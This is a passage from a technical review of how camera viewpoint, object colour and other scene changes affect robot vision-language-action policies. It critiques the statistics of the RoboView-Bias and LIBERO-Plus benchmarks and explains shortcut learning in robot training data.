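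The data support some of these conclusions better than others. Large changes in viewpoint lower π0's success a lot. But three of π0's four bias scores are close to what an unbiased policy would get by chance, and the benchmark's two sets of results conflict on whether colour or viewpoint matters more.

### Does viewpoint matter more than colour?

In the main tests, which vary one factor at a time, large changes of viewpoint affected π0 the most. Its bias coefficient was 85% across the 21 orbital camera poses, compared with 53% for camera distance, 38% for colour and 37% for small camera rotations. Its average success rate was 58% under the small rotations and 30% across the orbital poses.

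MOKA showed the opposite pattern, with a coefficient of 139% for colour, the highest of any agent, and 92% for camera pose. This fits its design, which corrects for camera pose but not for colour mismatches between the VLM and the detector.

The interaction test, which varies colour and camera pose together, reverses both orders. All its scores are percentages.

| Agent | Colour bias | Pose bias | Effect of pose on colour bias (IEC) | Effect of colour on pose bias (IEC) |
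|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA | 100 | 139 | 42 | 51 |
| SimpleAgent | 132 | 133 | 70 | 18 |
| π0 | 110 | 104 | 58 | 19 |
| Average | 114 | 125 | 57 | 30 |

Here pose matters more than colour for MOKA, and colour slightly more than pose for π0. Pose leads by 11 points in the averages that Liu and colleagues point to, but only because of MOKA. Without MOKA, the averages would be 121% for colour and 118% for pose. In the main tests, MOKA was the agent for which colour mattered more.

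The two sets of scores come from different conditions, which may explain some of the disagreement. The main colour test uses 141 colours and one camera, while the interaction test uses 21 cameras and probably only seven colours. π0's colour bias is nearly three times as high in the interaction test. The bias coefficient divides by average success, so it rises when a bad camera makes the whole task harder, and colour didn't necessarily make three times as much difference to the number of blocks π0 picked up.

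The formula also becomes very unstable when success is rare. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts with each of seven colours from a badly placed camera and fails all 70 times. The formula gives a colour bias of zero. If one attempt had succeeded by luck, the colour bias for that camera would be 245%. A few cameras like this could change whether colour or pose ranks higher in the table.

Whether viewpoint or colour matters more also depends on how far researchers vary each one. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees gave π0 about the same bias score as changing the block's colour. Only the much larger orbital changes gave a clearly higher score. Similarly, *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) found that a VLA called X-VLA did better with a quarter or half of each camera change than with the full change. A 6-degree turn and a change from red to grey have no common unit, so "viewpoint matters most" is only meaningful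 for a stated range of viewpoints and colours.

### How much bias would chance produce?

Even an unbiased policy will do better with some colours than with others by luck when it makes only five attempts with each.

We can calculate how large this effect is. If a policy has a true success rate *p* and makes *n* independent attempts, its measured success rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard deviation is the square root of this, and dividing it by the mean, *p*, gives the spread expected from chance:

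chance spread = √[(1 − *p*) / (*np*)]

With five attempts and a true success rate of 50%, an unbiased policy would get a bias coefficient of about √(0.5 / 2.5), or 45%.

Averaging over contexts doesn't solve the problem, because RoboView-Bias calculates the spread within each context before it averages. A spread can't be negative, so lucky and unlucky results never cancel out. Adding contexts only makes the average more likely to be close to 45%.

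The next table applies the formula to π0, using its average success rate for each factor.

| Visual factor | Average success | Reported bias | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | about 54% | 38% | 41% |
| Camera rotation | 58% | 37% | 38% |
| Camera distance | about 44% | 53% | 50% |
| Camera pose | 30% | 85% | 68% |

Only the score for camera pose is clearly higher than chance would produce. We can estimate how much of it is real. Chance and real differences add as squares, so with five attempts per instance

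reported² ≈ chance² + 0.8 × real²

The equation includes the factor of 0.8 because a policy's results vary less by chance when its true success rates are closer to 0 or 100%. For camera pose, the equation gives a real bias of about 57%, well below the reported 85% but still large.

These estimates rest on three assumptions, the first of which is that the attempts are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. In a simulator, attempts might share a random seed. If attempts at the same instance tend to succeed or fail together, chance produces a larger spread than the formula predicts.

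The second assumption is that each success rate comes from exactly five attempts, but Liu and colleagues say they made at least five. With six attempts, the expected spread for colour would fall from 41% to 38%, the figure they reported.

The third assumption, that π0 succeeds about equally often in every context, matters most. If it succeeded 10% of the time in half of the contexts and 50% in the other half, its average would still be 30%, but chance would produce a spread of about 89%, which is more than the reported pose bias. A context in which π0 always fails lowers the expected spread, because it contributes a score of zero. If one of nine contexts were like this, the expected spread for colour would drop from 41% to about 32%, and the reported 38% would then be evidence of some real colour bias. We therefore can't determine from the reported coefficient whether π0 is biased with respect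 to colour.

Chance also complicates comparisons between agents, because the spread it produces grows as the success rate falls. An unbiased agent would get MOKA's colour score of 139% if it succeeded in about 9% of attempts, and MOKA's pose score of 92% if it succeeded in about 19%. Liu and colleagues describe π0 as far more robust to colour than the agents built around VLMs, but the bias coefficients alone don't support that conclusion, because a difference between them can reflect ability as well as bias.

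Small samples are a common problem in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, repeats a warning from robotics researchers on the TRI LBM Team that many papers may be measuring statistical noise. The survey calculates that measuring a single success rate with a margin of error of ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts per policy.

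A small sample can also hide a real effect. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a real robot arm, ten times each in normal light and ten times each in light 11.5 times dimmer. No policy's number of successes changed by more than one. But the margin of error for each policy's change was about 40 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a large effect.

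### Why the success rates are more reliable

Chance affects the average success rates in RoboView-Bias much less than it affects the bias coefficients, because good and bad luck cancel out in an average. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) demonstrates this by repeatedly drawing six random attempts per variant from a set of 2,700 attempts at 54 task variants. In 95% of these samples, the overall score fell between 30.7 and 38.5, close to the average of 34.6, even though six attempts are too few to give a good estimate for a single variant.

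π0's success rate of 30% across the orbital poses probably comes from 1,155 attempts, which would give a margin of error of about three points. The 58% under small rotations probably comes from 495, with a margin of about four. The gap of 28 points between them is far too large to be luck. This is the best evidence in RoboView-Bias that a large change of viewpoint affects π0, and it doesn't depend on the bias coefficient at all. Strictly, though, a drop in average success measures a lack of robustness rather than bias.

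Liu and colleagues could reduce the effect of chance on the bias coefficient without running more attempts by combining each colour's results across all nine contexts before calculating it. Each colour would then have at least 45 attempts instead of five, and the spread expected from chance would fall from 41% to about 14%. This would make a real colour bias much easier to see, but it would hide the bias of a policy that prefers red in one part of the table and grey in another.

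RoboView-Bias's bias coefficient is misleading for agents that always fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tested a small VLA called Octo-Small in 68 simulated scenarios, including ten with altered lighting, five with altered colours and three with altered cameras. It failed in all 68, usually because the gripper missed the object. Because its success rate didn't vary, RoboView-Bias's formula would give it a coefficient of zero for every factor, which is the best possible score. Reporting "N/A", as Liu and colleagues did for SimpleAgent with GPT-4o, avoids this problem.

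### Do some viewpoints always fail?

Liu and colleagues found that every agent failed completely from some camera poses and did better from others than from its original pose. They show this with a plot of each agent's success from every camera in one context.

Chance could produce a similar plot. Suppose π0 had the same 30% success rate from all 21 poses and made five attempts from each. The probability of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so we would expect three or four poses to show no successes. We would also expect three or four to show a success rate of 60% or more.

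The interaction test gives better evidence that some viewpoints really are bad. It repeats every pose with several colours, and Liu and colleagues report that success varies more clearly from pose to pose than from colour to colour. If π0 failed every trial with all seven colours from one camera pose, that would be 70 failures in a row, which would almost never happen to a policy with a 30% chance of success per trial.

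A more controlled experiment supports the idea that moving a camera can improve on its original position. In *InfoField3D*, Lyu and Luo (2026) tested π0.5 without further training. They began with 697 third-person viewpoints from 80 simulated scenes, each with a limited view of the objects relevant to the task. For each viewpoint, their software recommended a nearby camera position with a better view. They also moved the camera the same distance in two other directions, to check whether any small move would help. They ran five attempts from each position.

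The recommended move raised average task completion by 11.7 points, substantially more than the two control moves. For viewpoints where π0.5 had initially completed 0 to 25% of the task, the gain was 42.4 points. Where it had completed more than 75%, the recommended move lowered completion by 2.4 points.

Some of the difference between these groups is probably luck. A viewpoint can fall into the lowest group because π0.5 had five unlucky attempts there, and the model would tend to do better on its next five attempts from any viewpoint. The average gain over all 697 viewpoints is more reliable because Lyu and Luo chose them for their limited view, not their poor results.

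This experiment doesn't show that π0.5 has a visual bias at every one of these viewpoints, because a better view can help by supplying missing information, such as the position of a handle that the camera couldn't see before. Liu and colleagues screened their scenes for clarity, so missing information is less likely to explain the results of RoboView-Bias. But an image can be clear enough for a person to recognise a block and still make the block's distance hard to judge.

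### Do agents really prefer strong colours?

All the agents consistently succeeded less often with grey and white blocks, and they generally did better with red and other strong colours. This pattern can be real even though π0's overall colour score was no higher than luck would produce in the chance calculation. The bias coefficient reflects the total spread and ignores which colours did badly, so a modest disadvantage for one family of similar colours can make little difference to it.

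Each colour has 45 attempts, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. With 141 colours, some will do much better or worse than average by luck, so π0's result with any single colour is unreliable. A group of 20 similar colours would have 900 attempts and a margin of about three points, so a consistent difference between pale and strong colours would be much harder to attribute to luck, especially when it appears in several agents.

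The cause is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents inherited the preference from the VLMs inside them. But all the agents worked at the same table in the same light, so low contrast between the table and the grey and white blocks could also explain the result.

π0's additional training may have contributed as well. If the demonstrations all used the benchmark's baseline red block, π0 had practised with red and with no other colour. This could explain why it does well with red, though not why it does worse with grey than with other colours it hadn't practised with.

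### Does viewpoint amplify colour bias?

The interaction effect coefficient averaged 57% for the effect of pose on colour bias and 30% for the reverse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interaction is asymmetric. The difference is large for SimpleAgent (70% against 18%) and π0 (58% against 19%), but it is reversed for MOKA (42% against 51%), which they acknowledge is an exception. A pattern found in two agents out of three isn't enough to call the asymmetry a general property of such systems.

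The test's design would produce some asymmetry even without any real interaction between colour and camera pose. If it used seven colours and 21 camera poses, the colour bias for each pose comes from seven success rates, while the pose bias for each colour comes from 21. An estimate based on seven values is less stable, so colour bias will appear to vary more across poses than pose bias does across colours.

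To estimate this effect roughly, suppose every combination of colour and camera had a true success rate of 30%. With ten attempts at each, we would expect coefficients of about 30% for the effect of pose on colour bias and about 16% for the effect of colour on pose bias, purely by chance. SimpleAgent and π0 got 18% and 19% for the effect of colour on pose bias, which is close to this chance level.

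Their coefficients of 70% and 58% in the other direction are well above it, so colour bias probably did change with the camera for these two agents. This doesn't show that a new viewpoint makes either agent more sensitive to colour, because harder views and complete failures can also raise the coefficient. To show that viewpoint amplifies colour bias, researchers would have to compare the percentage-point gap between red and grey across cameras with similar average success.

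### How far do the results extend?

RoboView-Bias is most informative about π0 as Liu and colleagues trained it. They started from π0-droid, a public version already trained on DROID, a large set of recordings from real robots. They then trained it on 350 demonstrations for 10,000 steps of 16 examples each, which comes to 160,000 examples, or about 457 per demonstration. The images came from the same two cameras throughout.

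Training like this could teach a policy to rely on a fixed relation between the camera and the robot. *The Moving Eye* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLAs often do this, and that adding more viewpoints to the training data isn't enough to prevent it. Researchers could test how much of π0's trouble with the orbital cameras comes from its demonstrations by training one copy with fixed cameras and another with varied cameras, then running both through RoboView-Bias.

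The additional training also makes it hard to compare π0 with MOKA and SimpleAgent, which weren't trained in the simulator. And π0 is the only VLA in the benchmark, so its results can't show whether VLAs in general are less biased than modular agents.

No other group appears to have published a rerun of RoboView-Bias, but a different benchmark, *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), provides a partial check. It tested versions of π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 trained on DROID and not on demonstrations from the test simulator. The table shows success rates in per cent on two simple tasks when either the external camera or the wrist camera was moved.

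| Policy | External camera moved | Wrist camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 50 | 10 |
| π0-FAST | 45 | 25 |
| π0.5 | 85 | 60 |

All three policies did worse when the wrist camera moved. These rates come from small samples. Yang and colleagues put the margin of error for ten attempts at about 30 points when success is near 50%. But the order was the same for every policy, and a separate statistical analysis also found that success depended more on the wrist camera's position.

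This result exposes a gap in RoboView-Bias, whose camera tests move only external cameras. A loose wrist-camera bracket might do more harm than any of the small disturbances Liu and colleagues tested. The benchmark also doesn't test lighting, which they leave for future work. In RoboLab, π0 succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light but in none when the scene was overexposed. π0.5 succeeded in 90% and 100%, respectively. The π0 results contradict Yang and colleagues' own description of the models as robust to lighting.

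The difference between π0 and π0.5 is also a reason not to apply RoboView-Bias's results to newer systems. Across RoboLab's 120 tasks, π0 succeeded in 5% of attempts and π0.5 in 28%. Liu and colleagues tested π0 and two VLMs available in 2025, on one grasping task in simulation. We can't tell from their results whether a more recent policy has the same preference for strong colours or the same difficulty with new viewpoints, or whether either effect would be as large on a physical robot.

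## How much performance do policies lose when the view or scene changes?

Other benchmarks cover more policies and tasks than RoboView-Bias, but they usually use a simpler measure, the drop in success when the scene changes. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this drop the generalisation gap in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*.

### Three earlier benchmarks

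Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a set of 19 simulated tasks with 11 adjustable factors, and used three of the tasks and seven of the factors in their experiments. They also tested a real robot trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations to pick up objects such as a drinks can. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in familiar conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% in new lighting and 80.6% with new distractor objects. Its success rate fell to 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera angles.

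The same patterned paper lowered the robot's performance by 3 points when it covered the wall behind the table and by 39 points when it covered the table itself, so the location of a visual change can matter more than the pattern.

With 12 attempts per new condition, these rates correspond to 32 successes out of 36 for backgrounds and 29 out of 36 for distractors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The much larger losses from table textures and camera angles are less likely to be. In simulation, too, new table textures and camera positions were harder than new lighting and distractors. But new backgrounds, the easiest change for the real robot, were harder than lighting or distractors in simulation. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because the real robot's training data contained many backgrounds. In simulation, the largest gap shrank from 40 points to under 10 when they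 increased the number of training environments from 5 to 100. The order of difficulty therefore depends partly on which factors varied in the training data.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 20 simulated tasks and 14 factors, including the colour and size of objects. Policies typically succeeded 30% to 50% less often when one factor changed, and at least 75% less often when all of them changed together. Distractors and changes to the target's colour or the lighting reduced success the most. Two policies that use depth images to build a 3D model of the scene were robust to camera changes.

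These losses are percentages of the reference success rate. They can be much larger than the drop in percentage points when a policy rarely succeeds, because it has few points to lose. PerAct, one of the 3D policies, fell from 34.5% to 6.4% when everything changed at once, a drop of 28 points, or 81% of its reference success rate.

Pumacay and colleagues also recreated four of the tasks on a real arm with 3D-printed objects. The simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real ones overall, but only 46% to 52% for object colour, camera pose and table texture. These three include both factors that RoboView-Bias tests, which is a reason to be careful about applying its simulated scores to physical robots.

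*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used fuzzing, a software-testing technique that generates many random inputs, to produce 18,604 scenes. The scenes varied in ten properties, such as object positions, brightness and camera position. Seven VLAs released between 2022 and 2024 performed poorly in general and did much worse when the lighting or camera changed. Those with large-scale pre-training were usually more robust.

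### How LIBERO-Plus works

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues released in October 2025, has become a common test for new VLAs. It builds on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They varied seven factors and generated 500 variants for each combination of group and factor, or 14,000 in total. They then removed variants that all or most of the models they tested could solve and balanced the rest, which left 10,030.

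| Factor | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | The third-person camera moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees | 1,599 |
| Arm position | The arm starts with different joint angles | 1,550 |
| Instruction | A language model rewrites the request | 1,537 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room, table or floor | 1,076 |
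| Image noise | Blur, fog or distortion like that of textured glass | 1,601 |
| Object layout | Extra objects appear, or the target moves | 1,525 |

Only the changes to camera viewpoint, lighting, background and image noise are purely visual. If the arm starts in a different position or the target moves, the robot has to make a different movement. Extra objects are mainly a visual change, but the layout score combines them with moved targets.

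The benchmark also sorts its variants into five difficulty levels by how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved each one, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. The levels therefore measure how hard a variant was for these models, not how much the scene changed. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a newer model also did worse at the hardest level, with 80.4% success at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5.

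### Which changes do the most damage?

Fei and colleagues tested ten VLAs. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for seven of them. These results guided the filtering, so they differ slightly from scores on the final benchmark.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm position | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
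| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |

Across all ten models, performance fell by an average of 62 points when the camera changed and 60 when the arm position changed. It fell by 40 points with image noise, 30 each with lighting and layout changes, 25 with rewritten instructions and 23 with background changes. These averages give extra weight to one design, because four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT or build on it.

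Seven of the ten models lost less than 18 points when the background changed, but WorldVLA lost 65. When the lighting changed, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points and the original OpenVLA lost 72. So although many models lose little performance under these changes, we can't assume that a new one will do as well.

The standard LIBERO score doesn't predict which models will handle changes in camera position or lighting. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differ by two points in unchanged scenes but by 55 when the camera moves. *MINERVA* (2026) describes policies with about a million parameters, thousands of times fewer than π0, and no language encoder or pre-trained vision. They reach about 95% on standard LIBERO, but none scored above 6.5% when the lighting changed.

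### Why the wrist camera matters

OpenVLA-OFT has versions with and without a wrist camera, which allows a fairly direct test of the camera's effect. The two versions do about as well as each other in unchanged scenes and with new backgrounds. When the third-person camera moves, however, the version with a wrist camera succeeds in 59.7% of attempts and the one without in 16.8%.

A policy can score well on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes by relying on the wrist camera, which the benchmark never moves, even if it can't use the view that changed. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) hid the wrist view during both training and testing. Their version of π0.5, trained with a fixed third-person camera, succeeded in 91.1% of attempts from that camera's usual position but 16.8% under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes. Its success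 rate was 45.7% when the camera turned on the spot, 13.2% when the camera moved around the scene and 1.1% when the camera's distance changed.

Having a wrist camera doesn't guarantee robustness. π0 also takes images from several cameras, but it scored only 15.8% when the third-person camera moved. Policies can also fail when the wrist camera itself moves. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved each camera separately in LIBERO's long tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of attempts when they moved the third-person camera and 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. They observed that shifting the wrist camera by just 3 centimetres could halve the success rate. They moved the two cameras by different amounts, so the results for each aren't strictly comparable, but Yang and colleagues also found in RoboLab that moving the wrist camera did more harm.

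### What are the policies relying on?

Fei and colleagues ran four further experiments to find out why some changes did so little damage.

**Extra objects and moved targets.** Fei and colleagues split the layout variants into those that added objects and those that moved the target. For five models, including π0 and UniVLA, extra objects made little difference but success dropped sharply when the target moved, so clutter was not the main cause of their layout losses. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where objects should be. The layout result alone doesn't prove this, because a policy could see the target in its new position but lack the skill to reach it there. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* supports the memorisation explanation.

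The mild effect of extra objects also contrasts with the results of THE COLOSSEUM, where distractors were among the most damaging changes. Pumacay and colleagues attribute their result partly to some models' lack of pre-training on real-world images.

When Fei and colleagues replaced every image with a black frame, success fell to almost zero, so the policies were not ignoring the cameras and replaying a memorised movement. When they blacked out only the third-person view, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. Much of the apparent robustness to lighting may therefore come from the wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less with the light. The wrist view might support even higher success rates, because a black frame is itself an unfamiliar input that could disrupt the policy.

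OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when its instructions were reworded, but it can do many tasks with no instructions at all, as Fang and colleagues also found. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions, its success on the Object tasks hardly changed, so neither language understanding nor keyword matching can explain its performance there. Its success fell significantly on the Long tasks, so it doesn't ignore language everywhere.

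Fei and colleagues also kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the cases they examined, the arm went for the original object. At least in these scenes, the policies didn't follow the instruction even when the task depended on it. The test doesn't show whether they were responding to the original object's appearance or to its usual location.

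### What happens when two things change at once?

Outside the laboratory, a new room usually changes the lighting, background and camera position together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with 15 pairs of changes to see whether each pair reduced performance more than the two separate effects would predict.

Let *s*<sub>00</sub> be the success rate with neither change, *s*<sub>10</sub> and *s*<sub>01</sub> the rates with only one of them, *s*<sub>11</sub> the rate with both, and *S* the sum of all four. Their "compositionality gap" is

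Δ = *s*<sub>11</sub>/*S* − [(*s*<sub>10</sub> + *s*<sub>11</sub>)/*S*] × [(*s*<sub>01</sub> + *s*<sub>11</sub>)/*S*]

This is the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts, if the policy makes equally many attempts under each of the four conditions. It simplifies to

Δ = (*s*<sub>11</sub>*s*<sub>00</sub> − *s*<sub>10</sub>*s*<sub>01</sub>)/*S*²

The gap is zero if each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. A negative gap means the two changes together remove more successes than they would in that case.

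In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of attempts with a moved camera and 85.75% with a new background. Assuming a success rate of 97.1% with neither change, it kept 59% of its successes when the camera moved and 88% when the background changed. Multiplying these percentages suggests it should keep about 52% with both changes, for a success rate of 50.6%. The actual rate with both was 37.7%, and Δ is about −0.016.

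The gap is negative for all 15 pairs, and Fei and colleagues found it statistically significant for 12. The other three all involve lighting. Fei and colleagues attribute the pattern to entangled internal representations, but simpler explanations are possible. For example, moving the camera might make the gripper land a centimetre off target, and changing the background might add another centimetre. If the gripper can tolerate an error of one centimetre but not two, the policy will succeed with either change alone but fail with both together.

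Whether a pair of changes counts as worse than expected also depends on the measure. In this experiment, changing the arm's position lowered the policy's performance by 58 points, and moving the camera lowered it by about 40. Those losses add up to more than the policy's original score. Both changes together lowered performance by 78 points, which is worse than independence predicts under Fei and colleagues' formula but less than the sum of the separate losses.

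Xie and colleagues reached a different conclusion in Factor World. They compared each pair of changes with the more damaging change alone. For 16 of 21 pairs, adding the milder change altered the success rate by less than 6%. The results still differ when the same measure is applied to LIBERO-Plus, where every pair was at least 18% worse than its more damaging change alone. This may be because the Factor World policies had trained in varied environments. Factor World's camera shifts were also much smaller, at only a few centimetres.

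### How much of the drop is visual bias?

Some of the drop may not be due to visual bias, because Fei and colleagues filtered out variants that were too easy but not those that were too unclear. Thick fog or a distant camera might make some variants impossible.

π0.5 succeeded in 16.8% of attempts on the camera variants before Huang and colleagues trained it on other viewpoints, and in 87.2% afterward, still without a wrist view. The great majority of those images must therefore contain enough information to do the task, so the earlier failures were mostly failures to use that information. This is strong evidence of visual bias with respect to camera pose.

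The drops are less useful for identifying which views or appearances a policy handles badly. OpenVLA-OFT's camera score on the final benchmark averages 56.4%, but it is 88.3% on the Spatial tasks and much lower on the others, down to 38.7% on the Long tasks. Researchers usually run each variant only once, so they can't tell a bad camera position from an unlucky attempt. LIBERO-Plus also doesn't vary the colour of the target object, so its results can't confirm or contradict RoboView-Bias's finding about grey and white blocks.

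### The best scores of late 2026

Some models train on scenes with the same kinds of changes as LIBERO-Plus, which makes the test much easier. Others train only on standard LIBERO and first encounter the changes during testing.

Among the models clearly in the untrained group, *StellaVLA* (2026) reports the highest score, 85.1%, but its model has the advantage of a demonstration to refer to as it works. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5%, and a model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 80.0%. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the models Fei and colleagues originally tested, scored 69.6%.

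*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists 79.6% for a model known to have trained on the variations, the version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained further. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher score, 87.8%, but it isn't clear whether its model also trained on the variations. It trained on "the official demonstrations", which could mean those of either LIBERO or LIBERO-Plus.

The total score can be misleading about visual robustness, because nearly half the variants change something other than the visual input. *X-World* (2026) scores 76.5%, seven points more than OpenVLA-OFT, largely because it performs far better when arm positions change, but it does worse than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera or background changes or the images are noisy. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) shows a similar pattern.

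The "visual" column in the table below combines the camera, lighting, background and noise scores, weighted by the number of variants. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Total | Visual | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Arm position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 76 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 31.9 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 70 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | 68.4 |
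| *PLaW-VLA* | 72.7 | 67 | 41.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 55.2 | 73.5 |
| Model in *RoboSeed* | 80.0 | 85 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 60.8 |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | 82.5 | 82 | 70.2 | 97.6 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 75.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on the variations | 79.6 | 92 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 30.3 |

PLaW-VLA's total is three points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's, but its visual score is nine points lower. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the variations has by far the best visual score in the table, although two models that weren't trained on them have higher totals. Camera changes remain difficult for most of the models without this training, but Leap-VLA has more trouble with lighting and backgrounds.

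Small differences between published scores may not mean much, because researchers don't all run or score the test the same way. *ELMO* (2026) points out that the official total counts every variant equally, so it isn't the plain average of the seven factor scores. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) reports 73.2%, 1.8 points more than OpenVLA-OFT, which means it compares against OpenVLA-OFT's plain average of 71.4% rather than its official total of 69.6%. StellaVLA's 85.1% may also be a plain average, but it would still be higher than MachEmbodied-U0's plain average of 83.1%. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a sample of only 1,506 variants.

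ELMO also reports that the benchmark's instructions can include codes from the filename, such as a camera identifier, even in variants that aren't supposed to change the language. ELMO's evaluation removes these codes. If other researchers leave them in, a policy gets a strange instruction as well as a new view, so its camera score may partly reflect the text.

A policy can score high on LIBERO-Plus and still rely on familiar arrangements. π0.5 scored 85.7% overall in ΔWAM's comparison. But *ASPIRE* (2026) reports that on the long tasks of LIBERO-Pro, a separate benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in only 8.0% of attempts when positions changed and 1.0% when tasks changed.

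## Why do policies come to depend on irrelevant visual cues?

Suppose a team records demonstrations of a robot reaching for a block. Camera A films all the demonstrations with the block on the left of the table, and camera B films all those with it on the right. A policy trained on these recordings could learn to find the block in each image and reach for it. But it could also learn to reach left whenever the image looks like camera A's and right whenever it looks like camera B's, without locating the block. Both rules fit every recording, so nothing in the training data favours the correct one. They lead to different actions only when the pairing changes, for example when camera B films a block on the left.

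In this example, the view is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine which action is right.

A policy can also learn a shortcut from a cue that never changes in its demonstrations. If every block is red, for example, looking for a red patch works as well as looking for a block. The LIBERO-Plus policies that failed when the target moved may have learned a similar shortcut, relying on the target's usual location. Because the cameras were fixed in π0's RoboView-Bias demonstrations, π0 may have learned to match image positions to table positions in a way that works only for those views.

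### What happens when the view predicts the target?

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the camera problem in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They used ten simulated LIBERO tasks in which the arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names that place. The original scenes contain two bowls, but the researchers removed one so that the policy never had to choose between them.

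One experiment trained a policy on two sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and range of viewpoints. It then tested the policy with the pairings swapped, so that bowls in the first set of positions appeared from the second range of viewpoints and vice versa. A policy that had learned to locate the bowl could still succeed, but one that relied on the viewpoint would reach for a place where the bowl had been in recordings from that viewpoint.

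The researchers tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which takes no language input; MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters; and π0, whose public version they trained further. People watched videos of the attempts and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for unclear or mixed behaviour and 0 for no shortcut, whether or not the robot completed the task.

Under some training conditions, all three policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the swapped tests. π0's earlier training on thousands of hours of robot recordings didn't prevent this.

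Widening the range of viewpoints in each sub-dataset reduced the shortcut, and so did moving the two ranges closer together. Including more bowl positions in each sub-dataset had a similar effect, as did interspersing the two sets of positions across the table instead of keeping them apart. The shortcut score fell before the success rate rose, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the stage when a policy had stopped going to the wrong place but had not yet learned to do the task.

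More bowl positions didn't help Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without instructions, the policy had trouble identifying which parts of the image mattered.

Adding viewpoints can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints in MiniVLA's training data from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, each view identified a single task, and success in the swapped tests dropped to zero. The number of viewpoints in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the risk of shortcuts unless we also know whether the viewpoints vary independently of the task.

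These experiments are strong evidence that a link between view and target can cause a shortcut, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers chose viewpoints near the point where a policy switches between reliable behaviour and the shortcut. They also used different settings for each policy, so the results don't show which policy is most vulnerable.

Xing and colleagues then tested π0 on a real arm. A tissue bag and a snack bag lay on the table in every demonstration. The left camera recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm putting the tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera recorded 20 of it doing the same with the snack bag. When they swapped the cameras, π0 succeeded in only 20% of attempts and had an average shortcut score of 0.6.

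They next added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success in the swapped tests rose to 75%, and the shortcut score fell to zero. Each bag was still filmed from only one viewpoint, but each viewpoint now appeared with two different instructions, so π0 could no longer tell what to do from the viewpoint alone.

Each condition had only ten trials, and the extra demonstrations also gave π0 more recordings of the task to train on. The additional recordings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because adding computer-generated views of the original demonstrations raised success to 55% without any new recordings.

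### Why do large datasets contain shortcuts?

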